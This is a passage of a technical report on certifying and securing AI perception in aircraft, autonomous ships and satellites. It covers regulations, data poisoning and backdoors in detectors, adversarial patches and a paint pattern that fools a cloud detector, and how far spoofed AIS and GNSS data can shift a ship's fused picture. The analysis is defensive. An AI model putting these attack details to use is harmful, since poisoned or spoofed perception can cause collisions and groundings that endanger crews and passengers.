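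$$\frac{94 \times 34}{100 \times 40} \approx 0.80$$

This is more informative than a proof that the network still detects a runway, because a landing system needs to know where the runway is. But like the proofs for sign detectors, it covers only changes the analyst specifies in advance.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, use a statistical method instead. They run the detector on images in which the runway's position is known and measure how much they must enlarge each predicted box to contain the runway. With 999 such images and a target of 90 percent, for example, they would sort the margins from smallest to largest and use the 900th. A new box enlarged by that margin has at least a 90 percent probability of containing the runway.

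The guarantee is attractive because it holds regardless of how the network works. But like random tests, it applies only on average over images from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not cover attacks. A detector could also meet the 90 percent target overall but fail on most approaches in heavy rain.

The fallback for a failed approach is to climb away and try again or land elsewhere. An aircraft approaching at 65 metres per second on the usual three-degree slope descends at about 3.4 metres per second. From 60 metres above the ground, it has less than 18 seconds before touchdown, and the monitor, the pilot and the engines each use some of that time to respond. A second attempt may fail in the same way if the cause of the network's error, such as the sun or a false runway, is still present, so the aircraft needs another landing aid or enough fuel to reach an airport where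 its camera works.

### Airworthiness security

Anyone who wants approval for such a system has to consider deliberate interference. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and RTCA, in the United States, jointly publish two documents about this. ED-202A (DO-326A at RTCA) sets out the process, and ED-203A (DO-356A) gives the methods. EASA accepts both as a way to comply with CS 25.1319, its security requirement for large aeroplanes.

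The process starts from the safety assessment. The safety team gives the security team the hazards and their severity, and the security team looks for ways somebody could cause the same hazards through the aircraft's electronics. For a landing system, the hazard might be guidance that leads the aircraft off the runway, and the attack might be a maintenance laptop that loads altered weights. The security team then adds a protection, such as a digital signature that the aircraft checks before accepting the file. The more severe the hazard, the higher the security assurance level the team has to meet in developing the protection, with level 3 the strictest. AIA's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) compares these levels to the assurance levels for safety. The security team sends the result back to the safety team, because a signature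 check can create a new hazard if it wrongly rejects a file that the aircraft needs.

According to AIA, the trade association of the American aerospace industry, this process falls short for machine learning. The documents help protect the software on the aircraft, but a trained model also depends on its training data and the computers used to train it. If an attacker adds a backdoor to the runway images at a data supplier, the developers can train the model, test it, sign the file and load it correctly with the backdoor still in place. The signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since the developers signed it.

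According to AIA, existing guidance does not protect against data poisoning, theft of the model for reverse engineering, or attacks that create conditions in which the aircraft never uses the model. The gap is even larger for software on the ground, which has a safety standard but no matching cybersecurity standard. AIA therefore wanted the first standard for machine learning in aviation to include security from the start. The association argued that otherwise companies might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and regulators could not approve them. The companies behind the paper, including GE Aerospace, Boeing and Honeywell, have a commercial interest in predictable approval, but this does not weaken their description of the gap.

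### How EASA would assess a trained model

EASA addresses much of this gap in the second issue of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, which gives non-binding guidance to companies seeking approval. EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can decide and act, but a person can overrule every decision. For example, a system that decides at the last moment whether to land or climb away is Level 2 if the pilot can overrule it. At Level 3, people have limited oversight or none, as when one operator supervises a fleet of drones.

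The safety guidance is based on the principle that an aircraft with an AI component must be at least as safe as one with an equivalent conventional system. Under objective SA-01, the developer has to identify the component's failure modes, choose performance measures that relate to them, and use these measures to estimate cautiously how often each failure will happen. For a runway detector, the developer would need separate rates for missed runways, false runways and misplaced corners, rather than only the average accuracy over all images.

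The estimate has to allow for the difference between the training images and the images in service. EASA suggests

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + \text{gap}$$

where *E*<sub>in</sub> is the error rate on the training data, *E*<sub>out</sub> is the expected error rate in service, and the gap is an upper bound from learning theory or from tests on other data. If the network misplaces the runway in 0.8 percent of training images and the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points, the safety assessment should assume 1.2 percent. Post-processing may then reduce the effect on the aircraft, as it did for the braking system. If the bound is so large that no useful requirement is left, the developer has to constrain the training or change the design of the aircraft's system.

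EASA notes that these error rates are averages, so it asks developers to look for parts of the operating domain where errors are unusually common and to add protection or restrictions there. This partly addresses the problem of the sign detector that fails in low sun, but only if the developers' data include enough images of such conditions. EASA also acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

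EASA's guidance also says that the aircraft should detect inputs outside the operating domain and stay safe when they occur. EASA considers detection fairly simple when the input is a few numbers but much harder when it is an image. If developers use two components as backups for each other, they should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. They also have to decide which data to record in service (SA-02) and set limits that reveal when an assumption no longer holds (SA-03). For a landing system, a rising number of abandoned approaches at one airport might show that somebody has repainted the runway.

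The strictest provision is that, for now, EASA will not accept AI components that contain any item at assurance level A or B. On a large airliner, a landing function that could cause a crash on its own would normally need level A. Developers may be able to keep the AI component at a lower level by giving the critical task to a conventional monitor and fallback, or by leaving the decision to the pilot. EASA plans to revisit the limit once it has more experience.

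This caution seems justified, because the collisions Bak and Tran found came from networks that are tiny by current standards and that researchers had examined for years. But the limit also excludes some systems that might be safer than the pilots they would replace, and without operating experience nobody can collect the evidence that would justify lifting it.

### Security objectives for machine learning

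EASA sets three security objectives. Developers should identify the security risks that could affect safety, including those specific to machine learning (IS-01), describe how they will reduce them (IS-02), and verify that the protections work (IS-03). The guidance mentions threats from adversarial inputs, poisoning and repeated queries that attackers use to study a model.

These objectives go further than ED-202A in that they apply to the data sets as well as to the system on the aircraft, so a developer would have to consider the supplier of runway images. They are less clear about objects outside the aircraft. EASA describes adversarial inputs as small changes to the model's input, but a false runway marking does not fit that description. Like the poster beside the taxiway, the marking also falls outside security rules about electronic interaction, so the guidance should explicitly require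 developers to consider such markings.

The proposed checks also have limits. EASA mentions STRIP as an example of how to test for poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious image and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, which it often does when a backdoor trigger controls the answer. Testers need an image that contains the trigger to expose the backdoor, and they may not have one before the model enters service. STRIP was also designed for models that sort images into classes, but a runway detector produces coordinates.

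EASA accepts that no known protection works in every case and that an AI component's protection may weaken faster than that of conventional equipment, so it wants systems with AI components to fail safely even under attacks that nobody foresaw. Developers can test this without inventing a new attack by replacing the runway detector's output with the worst possible one and checking whether the aircraft still avoids an accident.

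### Europe's rules at the end of 2026

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with general requirements for trustworthy AI in every area of aviation. A second proposal is meant to connect these requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, operators and other areas. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that it was still to come.

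EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal at first limits how critical an AI system may be, and that it does not permit learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain the model on the ground and introduce each new version through a controlled change. Because the model stays fixed during operation, developers can at least estimate its error rate before it flies.

Pilots have objected to the proposal. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that AI should have no operational authority, even limited, in safety-critical work. Some conventional automation already has such authority, including the F-16 system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The pilots' stronger argument is therefore that nobody can inspect a trained model's reasoning the way they can inspect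 a conventional program's. The conflict may also not arise in practice for years, since Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect Level 2 systems to be approved before 2035.

EASA has nevertheless begun to prepare for aircraft without a pilot. The proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* (EASA, 2026) covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A drone that avoids other aircraft with nobody watching falls under this new material.

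Part-IS, which is already in force, requires aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. Their duties include setting clear responsibilities and having a management system suited to their size and risks, according to JD Supra's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. The rules first took effect for design and production organisations and airports, and later for airlines, training organisations and air navigation services. They also cover the computers used to train models, which ED-202A leaves out, at least when an approved design organisation runs them. But Part-IS does not specify how to test a model for a backdoor.

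The EU's AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies its full rules for high-risk systems directly to products such as toys and medical devices, but relies on sector law for civil aviation. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law (EASA, 2026). New aviation rules on AI must take account of the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore meet these requirements through EASA's rules, and would have to do so when those rules take effect rather than by 2 August 2028, the Act's current general deadline for safety components in products.

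Developers also need a detailed standard, which EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are writing together as ED-324 and ARP6983. The responsible group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October 2026. A separate draft report covers security. AIA had asked for security protections in the first issue of the standard, and companies may find a report on "concerns" harder to use as proof of compliance than a standard.

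| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Part-IS, Regulation 2022/1645 | Applies since 16 October 2025 | EASA |
| Part-IS, Regulation 2023/203 | Applies since 22 February 2026 | EASA |
| *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding | EASA |
| *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | EASA |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September | Ryan |
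| Second proposal | Not yet published in September 2026 | Ryan |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, target date 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |
| Information security report | Draft, target date 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |

### The FAA's position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA intends to begin with low-risk uses and build on experience. EASA's approach is similar, but its guidance gives developers far more detail about the evidence they need.

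AIA noted that the draft roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity, although it did call for designers to protect the aircraft against AI failures. For aircraft in general, the FAA has required protection against electronic attacks through special conditions attached to individual approvals. In August 2024 it proposed replacing these with permanent rules similar to Europe's. The proposed rules would cover an attacker who alters a landing system's weights through a maintenance port, but they were not written to address the poisoning of the system's training images of runways years before the aircraft flies.

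## Ships: detecting other vessels, false position data and the new international code

A cargo ship usually has minutes to avoid a collision, while a landing drone may have only seconds. That leaves time to slow the ship, check a doubtful object with another sensor or consult a person on shore. But much of the ship's information about nearby traffic arrives by radio, in messages that anyone with the right transmitter can imitate.

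### From the sensors to the rudder

An autonomous ship typically combines cameras, radar, AIS and GNSS. A neural network finds vessels in the camera images. Fusion software then groups reports from the different sensors by vessel and keeps a list of the traffic. A collision-avoidance program uses the list to choose a course and speed, and the autopilot moves the rudder. A remote operator can monitor the system from shore and take over.

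| Input | What it provides | Can the ship verify the sender? | Failure without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and neural network | Type and direction of visible objects | There is no sender, but the scene can deceive the network | Fog, glare or darkness |
| Radar | Distance and direction of objects | There is no sender, but false echoes are possible | Waves or rain hide a small boat |
| AIS | Other ships' identity, position, course and speed | No | A boat has no transmitter, or its crew has switched it off |
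| GNSS | The ship's own position, speed and time | Not with civilian GPS | A faulty receiver or antenna |

Praestegaard Larsen, Rauffet and Espes point out in *SAFE-MASS Sociotechnical Array Framework for Evolving Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that AIS has been standard equipment since 2002 but has no authentication, so an attacker can inject data that misleads an autonomous ship. Galileo now broadcasts a cryptographic code that suitable receivers can check, but civilian GPS does not.

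The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the rules for avoiding collisions, known as COLREG. To apply them, the program first calculates how close another vessel will come and when:

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r} + t\,\mathbf{v}|$$

Here **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the ship, **v** is its relative velocity, *t* is the time until the two are closest and *d* is the distance between them at that time.

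Suppose the ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another vessel is 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) ahead and the same distance to the right, heading west at the same speed. The formula gives a distance of zero after 15 minutes, which means a collision. Under COLREG, a ship that has a crossing vessel on its right must normally give way, so the program should slow the ship or turn it to pass behind the other vessel.

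### What a false position does to the decision

The program needs a limit on *d*, or the ship would give way to every vessel on the horizon. Suppose the limit is half a nautical mile. If the program relies on AIS alone, and a false message places the other vessel one nautical mile too far north, the calculated distance is 0.7 nautical miles, so the ship keeps its course and the two vessels collide.

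A false GNSS position can have the same effect. AIS messages contain latitude and longitude, so the ship must subtract its own position to find how far away the other vessel is. If a spoofed signal places the ship one nautical mile too far south, every AIS vessel appears one nautical mile too far north relative to the ship, although their messages are correct. Radar and cameras measure distance and direction from the ship, so they still show where the other vessels are.

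Interference can also affect many ships at once. A simple spoofer transmits from a single antenna, and every receiver that accepts its signal calculates the same position. The ships then broadcast that position over AIS, so they all appear to be in the same place.

| False information | What the program does | Possible harm | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vessel that does not exist | Gives way to it | The ship leaves its channel or turns towards a real vessel | Radar and camera find nothing there |
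| A missing vessel | Keeps course and speed | Collision | Any other sensor that detects the vessel |
| A false position for another vessel | Turns too late, the wrong way or not at all | Collision | A radar echo somewhere else |
| A false position for the ship itself | Corrects an error that is not there | Grounding or collision | Radar distance to a landmark on the chart, or water depth |

An attacker could combine a false vessel with a false GNSS signal. A false vessel on the ship's right might make the ship turn right, towards shallow water. The program can prevent a grounding by checking the new course against the chart, but not if the false GNSS signal has also shifted the ship's position on the chart.

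### How fusion limits the damage

Fusion software often gives more weight to the sensor that is normally more accurate. In one dimension, a common way to combine an AIS position *x*<sub>a</sub> with a radar position *x*<sub>r</sub> is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sigma_r^2\,x_a + \sigma_a^2\,x_r}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

where *σ*<sub>a</sub> and *σ*<sub>r</sub> are their typical errors. If these are 10 metres for AIS and 50 metres for radar, AIS gets 96 percent of the weight. The unauthenticated source therefore has the most influence.

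The software first checks whether the two reports are close enough to belong to one vessel. They typically differ by about 51 metres, and a designer might accept up to three times that, or 153 metres. An attacker who falsifies the AIS position by 150 metres passes this check and moves the combined position by 144 metres. A larger error fails the check, and the list then contains two vessels, one real and one false. As long as radar detects the real vessel, an attacker can shift its position by no more than about 150 metres, which hardly matters in the open ocean but could matter in a channel 300 metres wide.

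Designers can make a ship's response to an unconfirmed vessel depend on which source reported it. If only radar detects something, the ship should assume it is real, because small boats often carry no AIS. If only AIS reports a vessel where radar should easily detect it, the ship could slow down and point a camera at the reported position before making a large turn. An attacker could then delay the ship with false vessels, but a delay is usually much less dangerous than a turn into shallow water. COLREG warns crews against making assumptions from scanty information, which seems to include a single unauthenticated message.

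### Satellite navigation interference at sea

In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS receivers of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. Their signal gradually replaced the real one without setting off an alarm. The yacht seemed to drift, and by correcting for this the crew steered it off its real course. An autopilot that follows GNSS would make the same correction.

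A ship can check for falsified position data by comparing its reported position with one calculated from its heading and speed through the water. But currents also move the ship. If the run-time monitor allows for an unknown current of half a knot, an attacker can shift the reported position at half a knot without triggering an alarm, which adds up to 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) in four hours. Near land, radar can reveal the error much sooner by measuring the distance to the coast.

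Two accidents in 2025 drew attention to navigation interference. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea. Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, considered GPS jamming the likely cause. In June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz, while interference was disrupting the navigation of hundreds of ships a day in the region. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that initial information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, and the owner of *Front Eagle* said there was no suggestion of outside interference.

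These statements do not establish that interference caused either accident, because Windward's assessment is an outside analysis of ship tracks and the statements about the tankers came within days of the collision. Both accidents are also weak evidence about autonomous ships, since they involved conventional ships with crews and none of the statements gives AI as a cause. The interference around them is stronger evidence, because it shows that the position input can fail across a whole region even when nobody is targeting a particular ship. A shipping company can count the days of interference on a route, as it does with fog, and include them in its fault tree.

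In May 2026, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a resolution to introduce the VHF data exchange system (VDES) as an alternative to AIS (IMO, 2026). The new regulations should enter into force on 1 January 2028. VDES carries more data and adds authentication, which should make it harder to send messages from ships that do not exist. However, authentication verifies only who sent a message, so if a spoofer has deceived the sender's GNSS receiver, VDES will deliver an authenticated message with a false position. Because VDES is only an alternative to AIS, autonomous ships will probably also have to deal with unauthenticated AIS messages for years.

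### Attacks on the vessel detector

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), by researchers at the University of Plymouth, proposes this kind of test for the AI in autonomous vessels. It provides a checklist that testers can adapt to different systems and use both during design and after a vessel enters service. The researchers applied it to the AI of a real maritime system and found numerous vulnerabilities, including poisoning and adversarial patches.

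A companion paper by Walter, Barrett, Walker and Tam, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), tested attacks in real surroundings. Several worked, with effects of varying severity, but they behaved differently in the changing conditions at sea than in the laboratory. A year earlier, RAND's tests with a Jeep had found a similar gap between digital and printed patches.

The Plymouth researchers call their framework highly effective, but they designed it themselves, and a checklist that finds many weaknesses may still miss others. Their findings concern the AI component and do not show how often a deceived detector would lead to a collision on a ship that also has radar. Praestegaard Larsen and colleagues warned in 2026 that attackers could exploit learned decision-making to make a ship behave dangerously, but they cite papers from 2023 and 2024 for this.

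Distance limits how well a printed patch works at sea. For a camera that covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels, a 10-metre-wide patch on the side of a ship is about 2 pixels wide at 4.2 nautical miles, the distance between the vessels in the crossing example. That is too small to show a detailed pattern. At 500 metres the patch is about 37 pixels wide and might work. A ship approaching a stationary vessel at 12 knots covers 500 metres in 81 seconds, which may be too little time for a large ship to stop. Patches are therefore a greater concern in harbours, and for small autonomous boats that rely mainly on cameras, than for a cargo ship in open water. For the cargo ship, false AIS and GNSS data are the more practical attack because they work at distances where the program makes its decisions.

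A backdoor does not have this limitation if its trigger is large and common, such as a hull colour. A poisoned detector could miss every ship of that colour.

### Which ships the MASS Code covers

Until 2026, IMO had no code for autonomous ships. Its treaties were written for ships with a crew on board to do the work. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or the MASS Code, is meant to fill the gaps in those treaties. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July.

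The Code applies to cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and have systems for autonomous or remote operation. It also covers the shore centres that operate them. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Many of today's small uncrewed survey boats are below that size.

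A ship comes under the Code only if its technology supports or replaces work that a crew on board would otherwise do, and if the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The Code then applies function by function, so a ship with a full crew can come under it because a computer handles collision avoidance.

The Code is not mandatory, and almost every provision uses the word "should". IMO plans to replace it with a binding version.

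| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Committee begins work on a framework for gathering experience with the Code |
| 2028 | Development of the mandatory Code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

The framework for gathering experience is already late. The working group ran out of time to discuss it in May, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Some members also warned that meeting the 2030 date should not matter more than the quality of the rules.

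### Risk assessment and software

The Code sets no numerical safety target comparable to aviation's limits per flight hour. An autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and the flag state and the applicant agree on how to judge this. The comparison is difficult. Praestegaard Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that human factors contribute, directly or indirectly, to 80 to 90 percent of incidents at sea. But crews also prevent accidents that no statistic records, and the people who design and supervise an autonomous ship can make mistakes too, so removing the crew would not necessarily prevent most of those incidents.

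The risk assessment should cover cyber incidents and software failures as well as fires and damaged components. IMO refers applicants to several methods, including STPA. The STPA-SynSS version would suit the Code's combination of hazards well because it analyses safety and security together. Under the Code, protective measures should also account for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and should consist mainly of independent layers. GNSS jamming is a good test of these measures because it can remove the ship's own position and distort the AIS picture at the same time.

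Each autonomous system needs a specified operating domain and should be able to detect whether it is inside that domain. A ship may still be able to continue its voyage when one system leaves its domain. For example, if fog makes the camera unusable but the ship can still navigate safely by radar, the ship is in a "degraded state". If the whole ship can no longer stay within its limits, it should enter a planned fallback state, such as anchoring or moving slowly. The fallback must not itself create an intolerable risk, so holding position by GNSS cannot be the only response to GNSS interference.

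The chapter on software sets out eight principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. Under these principles, software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", but developers usually cannot explain why a neural network overlooked a particular boat. They can explain where the training data came from and how they tested the network. If the ship keeps a separate list of vessels, they can also show why the collision-avoidance program turned the ship. A flag state that accepts this evidence could approve a camera detector, but a strict reading of the explainability principle might exclude most neural networks.

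A software update can require a new survey if it may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. This should normally include updates that retrain a vessel detector. But the Code does not mention retraining, so an owner might argue that a more accurate model affects none of the three.

### Cybersecurity under the Code

The shore control centre is an obvious target, as the SISMECA case study of a ship assumed. Under the Code, the ship's operators should be able to detect an intrusion at the centre early and cut it off from the ship through a separate mechanism. The ship then enters a fallback state until a secure centre, or someone on board, can take control. These provisions limit what an attacker can do after getting in, which the case study's intrusion detector could not do by itself.

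Under the Code, data that passes between ship and shore should come from "authorized authenticated sources". This protects commands to the ship and the pictures the operator sees. It does not help with AIS messages from other ships, which have no authentication, or with civilian GPS. The Code separately calls for means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference", which a flag state could reasonably apply to spoofing.

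IMO's general guidance on cyber risk, *MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.4*, might cover a printed pattern that makes a detector miss a boat. It defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that actually or potentially harms a computer system or the information it processes. The pattern harms that information, although nobody has touched the computer. The definition is therefore broader than aviation's concept of electronic interaction, which excludes the poster beside the taxiway. It is not yet clear whether assessors will read the definition this way.

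### What remote operators have to do

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master can work from shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, although several can take turns during a voyage.

Remote operators should have at least the qualifications that the international STCW convention requires of seafarers doing the same work, plus training in remote operation and on the particular ship. The UK government's *Competency Tables* for remote operators at management level include knowledge of cybersecurity regulations, which candidates can demonstrate through approved training, simulators or an examination. Simulator exercises should include a spoofed position, because knowing the regulations will not help an operator recognise one.

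Under the Code, operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function, with enough time and information to understand the situation first. The override has to be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. The information on the screen should also be independent. If operators see only the fused list of vessels, a false vessel on it will look real to them. Separate camera and radar pictures give them a chance to notice the error.

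The Code allows one centre to operate several ships, and interference could make them all need help at once. In the earlier example, a shore operator sent the command to a single ship after a minute, including 10 seconds to notice the alarm. If five ships raise the alarm together and the operator spends the remaining 50 seconds on each in turn, the last one waits 260 seconds and travels 1,600 metres at 12 knots. IMO partly anticipates this. Abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should trigger an alarm, operators should be able to pass ships to another workstation, and adding a second ship to a centre may require a review of the approval. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but a flag state could derive one from exercises in which all the ships lose GNSS together.

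*Guidelines for cyber security* (iTrust, 2023), from a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, gives more specific advice and concentrates on uncrewed ships controlled from shore. It warns that these ships cannot judge when their own autonomy is failing and rely on operators to notice. Under the Code, by contrast, each system should detect when it leaves its operating domain. A detector that fails to do this is most dangerous when its output looks normal, because the operator then has no reason to intervene.

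IMO has not settled how to treat the centres under the STCW convention. A flag state may count a centre as part of the ship's bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules apply there too. According to IMO, one delegation objected that nobody has enough experience with the centres to decide this. The Committee plans to issue guidance first and develop binding training standards later.

The rules on records should help investigators. The ship has to store its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the voyage and the automated decisions. Investigators can work out whether a sensor, the model or a false message caused a wrong turn if the records include the raw camera images, radar echoes and received AIS messages, but not from the fused list alone.

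### Do the rules require attacks on the model?

The Code's annex on approval comes closest to requiring adversarial testing. In the test plan, the applicant should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing", as well as the cybersecurity features that protect critical components. A flag state could read this as calling for tests with adversarial images, false AIS messages and spoofed positions, but a developer could also meet the wording by testing only a blank image and an impossible speed. The Code does not mention adversarial inputs, poisoning or backdoors, so it does not clearly require anyone to test the trained model by attacking it.

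More detailed rules come from classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Their international association, IACS, has two requirements on cyber resilience, E26 and E27, which the MASS Code cites in a footnote. Both apply to ships contracted for construction since 1 July 2024. E26 applies to the ship as a whole and covers identifying equipment, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. E27 applies to individual systems on board and lists security functions such as user identification and protection against malicious software. Together they should make it harder to replace the detector's weights or enter the ship's network. Neither requires tests of how the detector responds to a hostile image, and a model with a backdoor could run on a computer that meets both.

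Individual societies also publish guidance on autonomous ships, and the Norwegian society DNV has a recommended practice on assuring systems that use AI. Such a practice is not a general requirement, but a shipowner can write it into a contract. In 2023, iTrust reviewed the societies' guidance on autonomous ships and found that most of it concerned secure design and functional requirements. It lacked advice on particular threats that engineers and inspectors could apply quickly.

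iTrust's own guidelines try to provide this advice. They go through the shore centre, the communication links, the ship controller and the navigation system, list possible attacks on each, and end with a checklist. They acknowledge that some AI models are susceptible to adversarial attacks. However, the guidelines are for reference only and at the user's own risk, so they cannot oblige anyone to test a model. Assessors should also check the figures before using them to estimate probabilities. iTrust repeats a security company's claim that attacks on industrial control equipment rose by 900 percent in three years, but the numbers it gives, 50 in 2017 and 310 in 2019, amount to a rise of 520 percent.

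None of these documents clearly requires developers to test the model itself against attack. Flag states approve the test plan for each ship, so they could ask for such tests before the mandatory Code takes effect. The tests could include a false GNSS position that drifts at half a knot, a vessel that appears on AIS but not on radar, and a run in which the camera detector reports clear water whatever is ahead. If the ship hits the test target in the last test, its safety depends on the detector, and the developer has to show how well the detector resists attack.

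## Satellites: image screening, pointing and control in orbit

A shore operator can usually reach a ship within seconds, but a satellite in low orbit is in range of a ground station for only minutes at a time, so its software has to act alone between contacts. Satellites have already used trained networks to discard images, choose where to point their instruments and change their orientation, and researchers are testing networks that guide one spacecraft towards another.

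| Function | Example | What the network's output determines | Cost of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image screening | ESA's Phi-sat-1, launched in 2020 | Whether an image goes to the ground | A lost image |
| Choosing a target | JPL's dynamic targeting test, 2025 | Where the camera points next | A missed observation |
| Attitude control | The University of Würzburg's test on InnoCube, 2025 | How hard each reaction wheel turns the satellite | Loss of power or contact, perhaps of the satellite |
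| Approach to another object | Simulations and laboratory tests | Where the other object seems to be | A collision, which can leave debris |

### Discarding images and choosing targets

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any moment, so many satellite images show little else. The European Space Agency (ESA) satellite Phi-sat-1 saved bandwidth by using a neural network to label each image as cloudy or not and sending down only the clear ones (Du, Law and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, 2021). Phi-sat-2, which ESA launched in 2024, runs several AI applications, including ones that detect clouds and ships.

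If the satellite mislabels a clear image as cloudy and discards it, only one image is lost, but nobody on the ground can see that the sky was clear. Operators could check by having the satellite send a thumbnail of every discarded image. A thumbnail at a sixteenth of the original width and height needs 1/256 of the data and still shows whether the image contains clouds.

In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported a test in which the network's output also affected where the satellite pointed. CogniSAT-6, a small satellite operated by Open Cosmos, tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. A processor from Ubotica searched the image for clouds, and the software then chose where to aim the camera. The whole sequence took less than 90 seconds, with no person involved.

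If the network mistakenly detects a cloud, the satellite points away from a clear area and may not pass over it again for days. The harm stays small as long as conventional software limits how far and how often the satellite turns, because too many turns could drain the battery.

### Painting a false cloud

Du and colleagues tested whether a pattern on the ground could make a cloud detector discard clear images. They rebuilt the Phi-sat-1 detector from its published description. Their version had about 1.3 million weights and labelled 95 percent of test images correctly.

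They then designed a 100 by 100 pixel pattern, which covers less than 4 percent of an image, and inserted it digitally into 400 clear test images. The detector uses three bands of light, one of them invisible to people. To make sure the pattern could be built, the researchers measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light and limited the pattern to mixtures of them. In some versions, they also matched the pattern's visible colours to the surrounding landscape.

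| Pattern in the image | Clear images that the detector still labelled as clear |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any colours, even impossible ones | 3% |
| Mixtures of real paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to a single existing paint | 19% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 28% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 37% |
| Four quarter-size patterns close together, without camouflage | 62% |
| Four quarter-size patterns far apart, without camouflage | 87% |

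The four small patterns cover the same total area as the large one but are much less effective, so an attacker could not easily spread the paint over several sites.

Using more bands was a much better defence than using a larger network. With all 13 bands that the imaging satellite records, the detector labelled 96 percent of the attacked images correctly, even though the researchers designed a new pattern against it. Two detectors with twice as many weights but only three bands scored 38 and 25 percent. With each additional band, the attacker has to match another value with the same paint.

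The researchers never painted the pattern, which would measure 2 by 2 kilometres at 20 metres per pixel. They point out that some airports and solar farms are larger, but few attackers would own a site that large. For a camera with a resolution of 5 metres, the pattern would shrink to 500 by 500 metres, which is easier to build but still hard to hide. The digital results also leave out much of what weather and dirt would do to real paint. An attacker who can get into the satellite's computer has an easier way to hide a place, as a demonstration on another ESA satellite showed in 2023.

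### A trained network turns a satellite

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite orbiting at a height of 520 kilometres, uses three reaction wheels to control its attitude, the direction in which it points. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. On 30 October 2025, a trained network controlled the wheels. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit.

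The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. Once a second, it receives 39 numbers that describe the pointing error, the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, and it outputs a torque for each wheel. In the first test, it brought the satellite to within 1 degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds. Over the remaining 276 seconds, the error stayed below 0.7 degrees.

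Conventional software limited what the network could do. It capped the wheels at 1,000 revolutions per minute on two axes and 500 on the satellite's long axis, far below their maximum speed. A run-time monitor called the Safety Cage would also have switched the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis.

The team's figures are enough to calculate the fastest rotation that a faulty network could cause under these caps. If the satellite and the wheel both start at rest,

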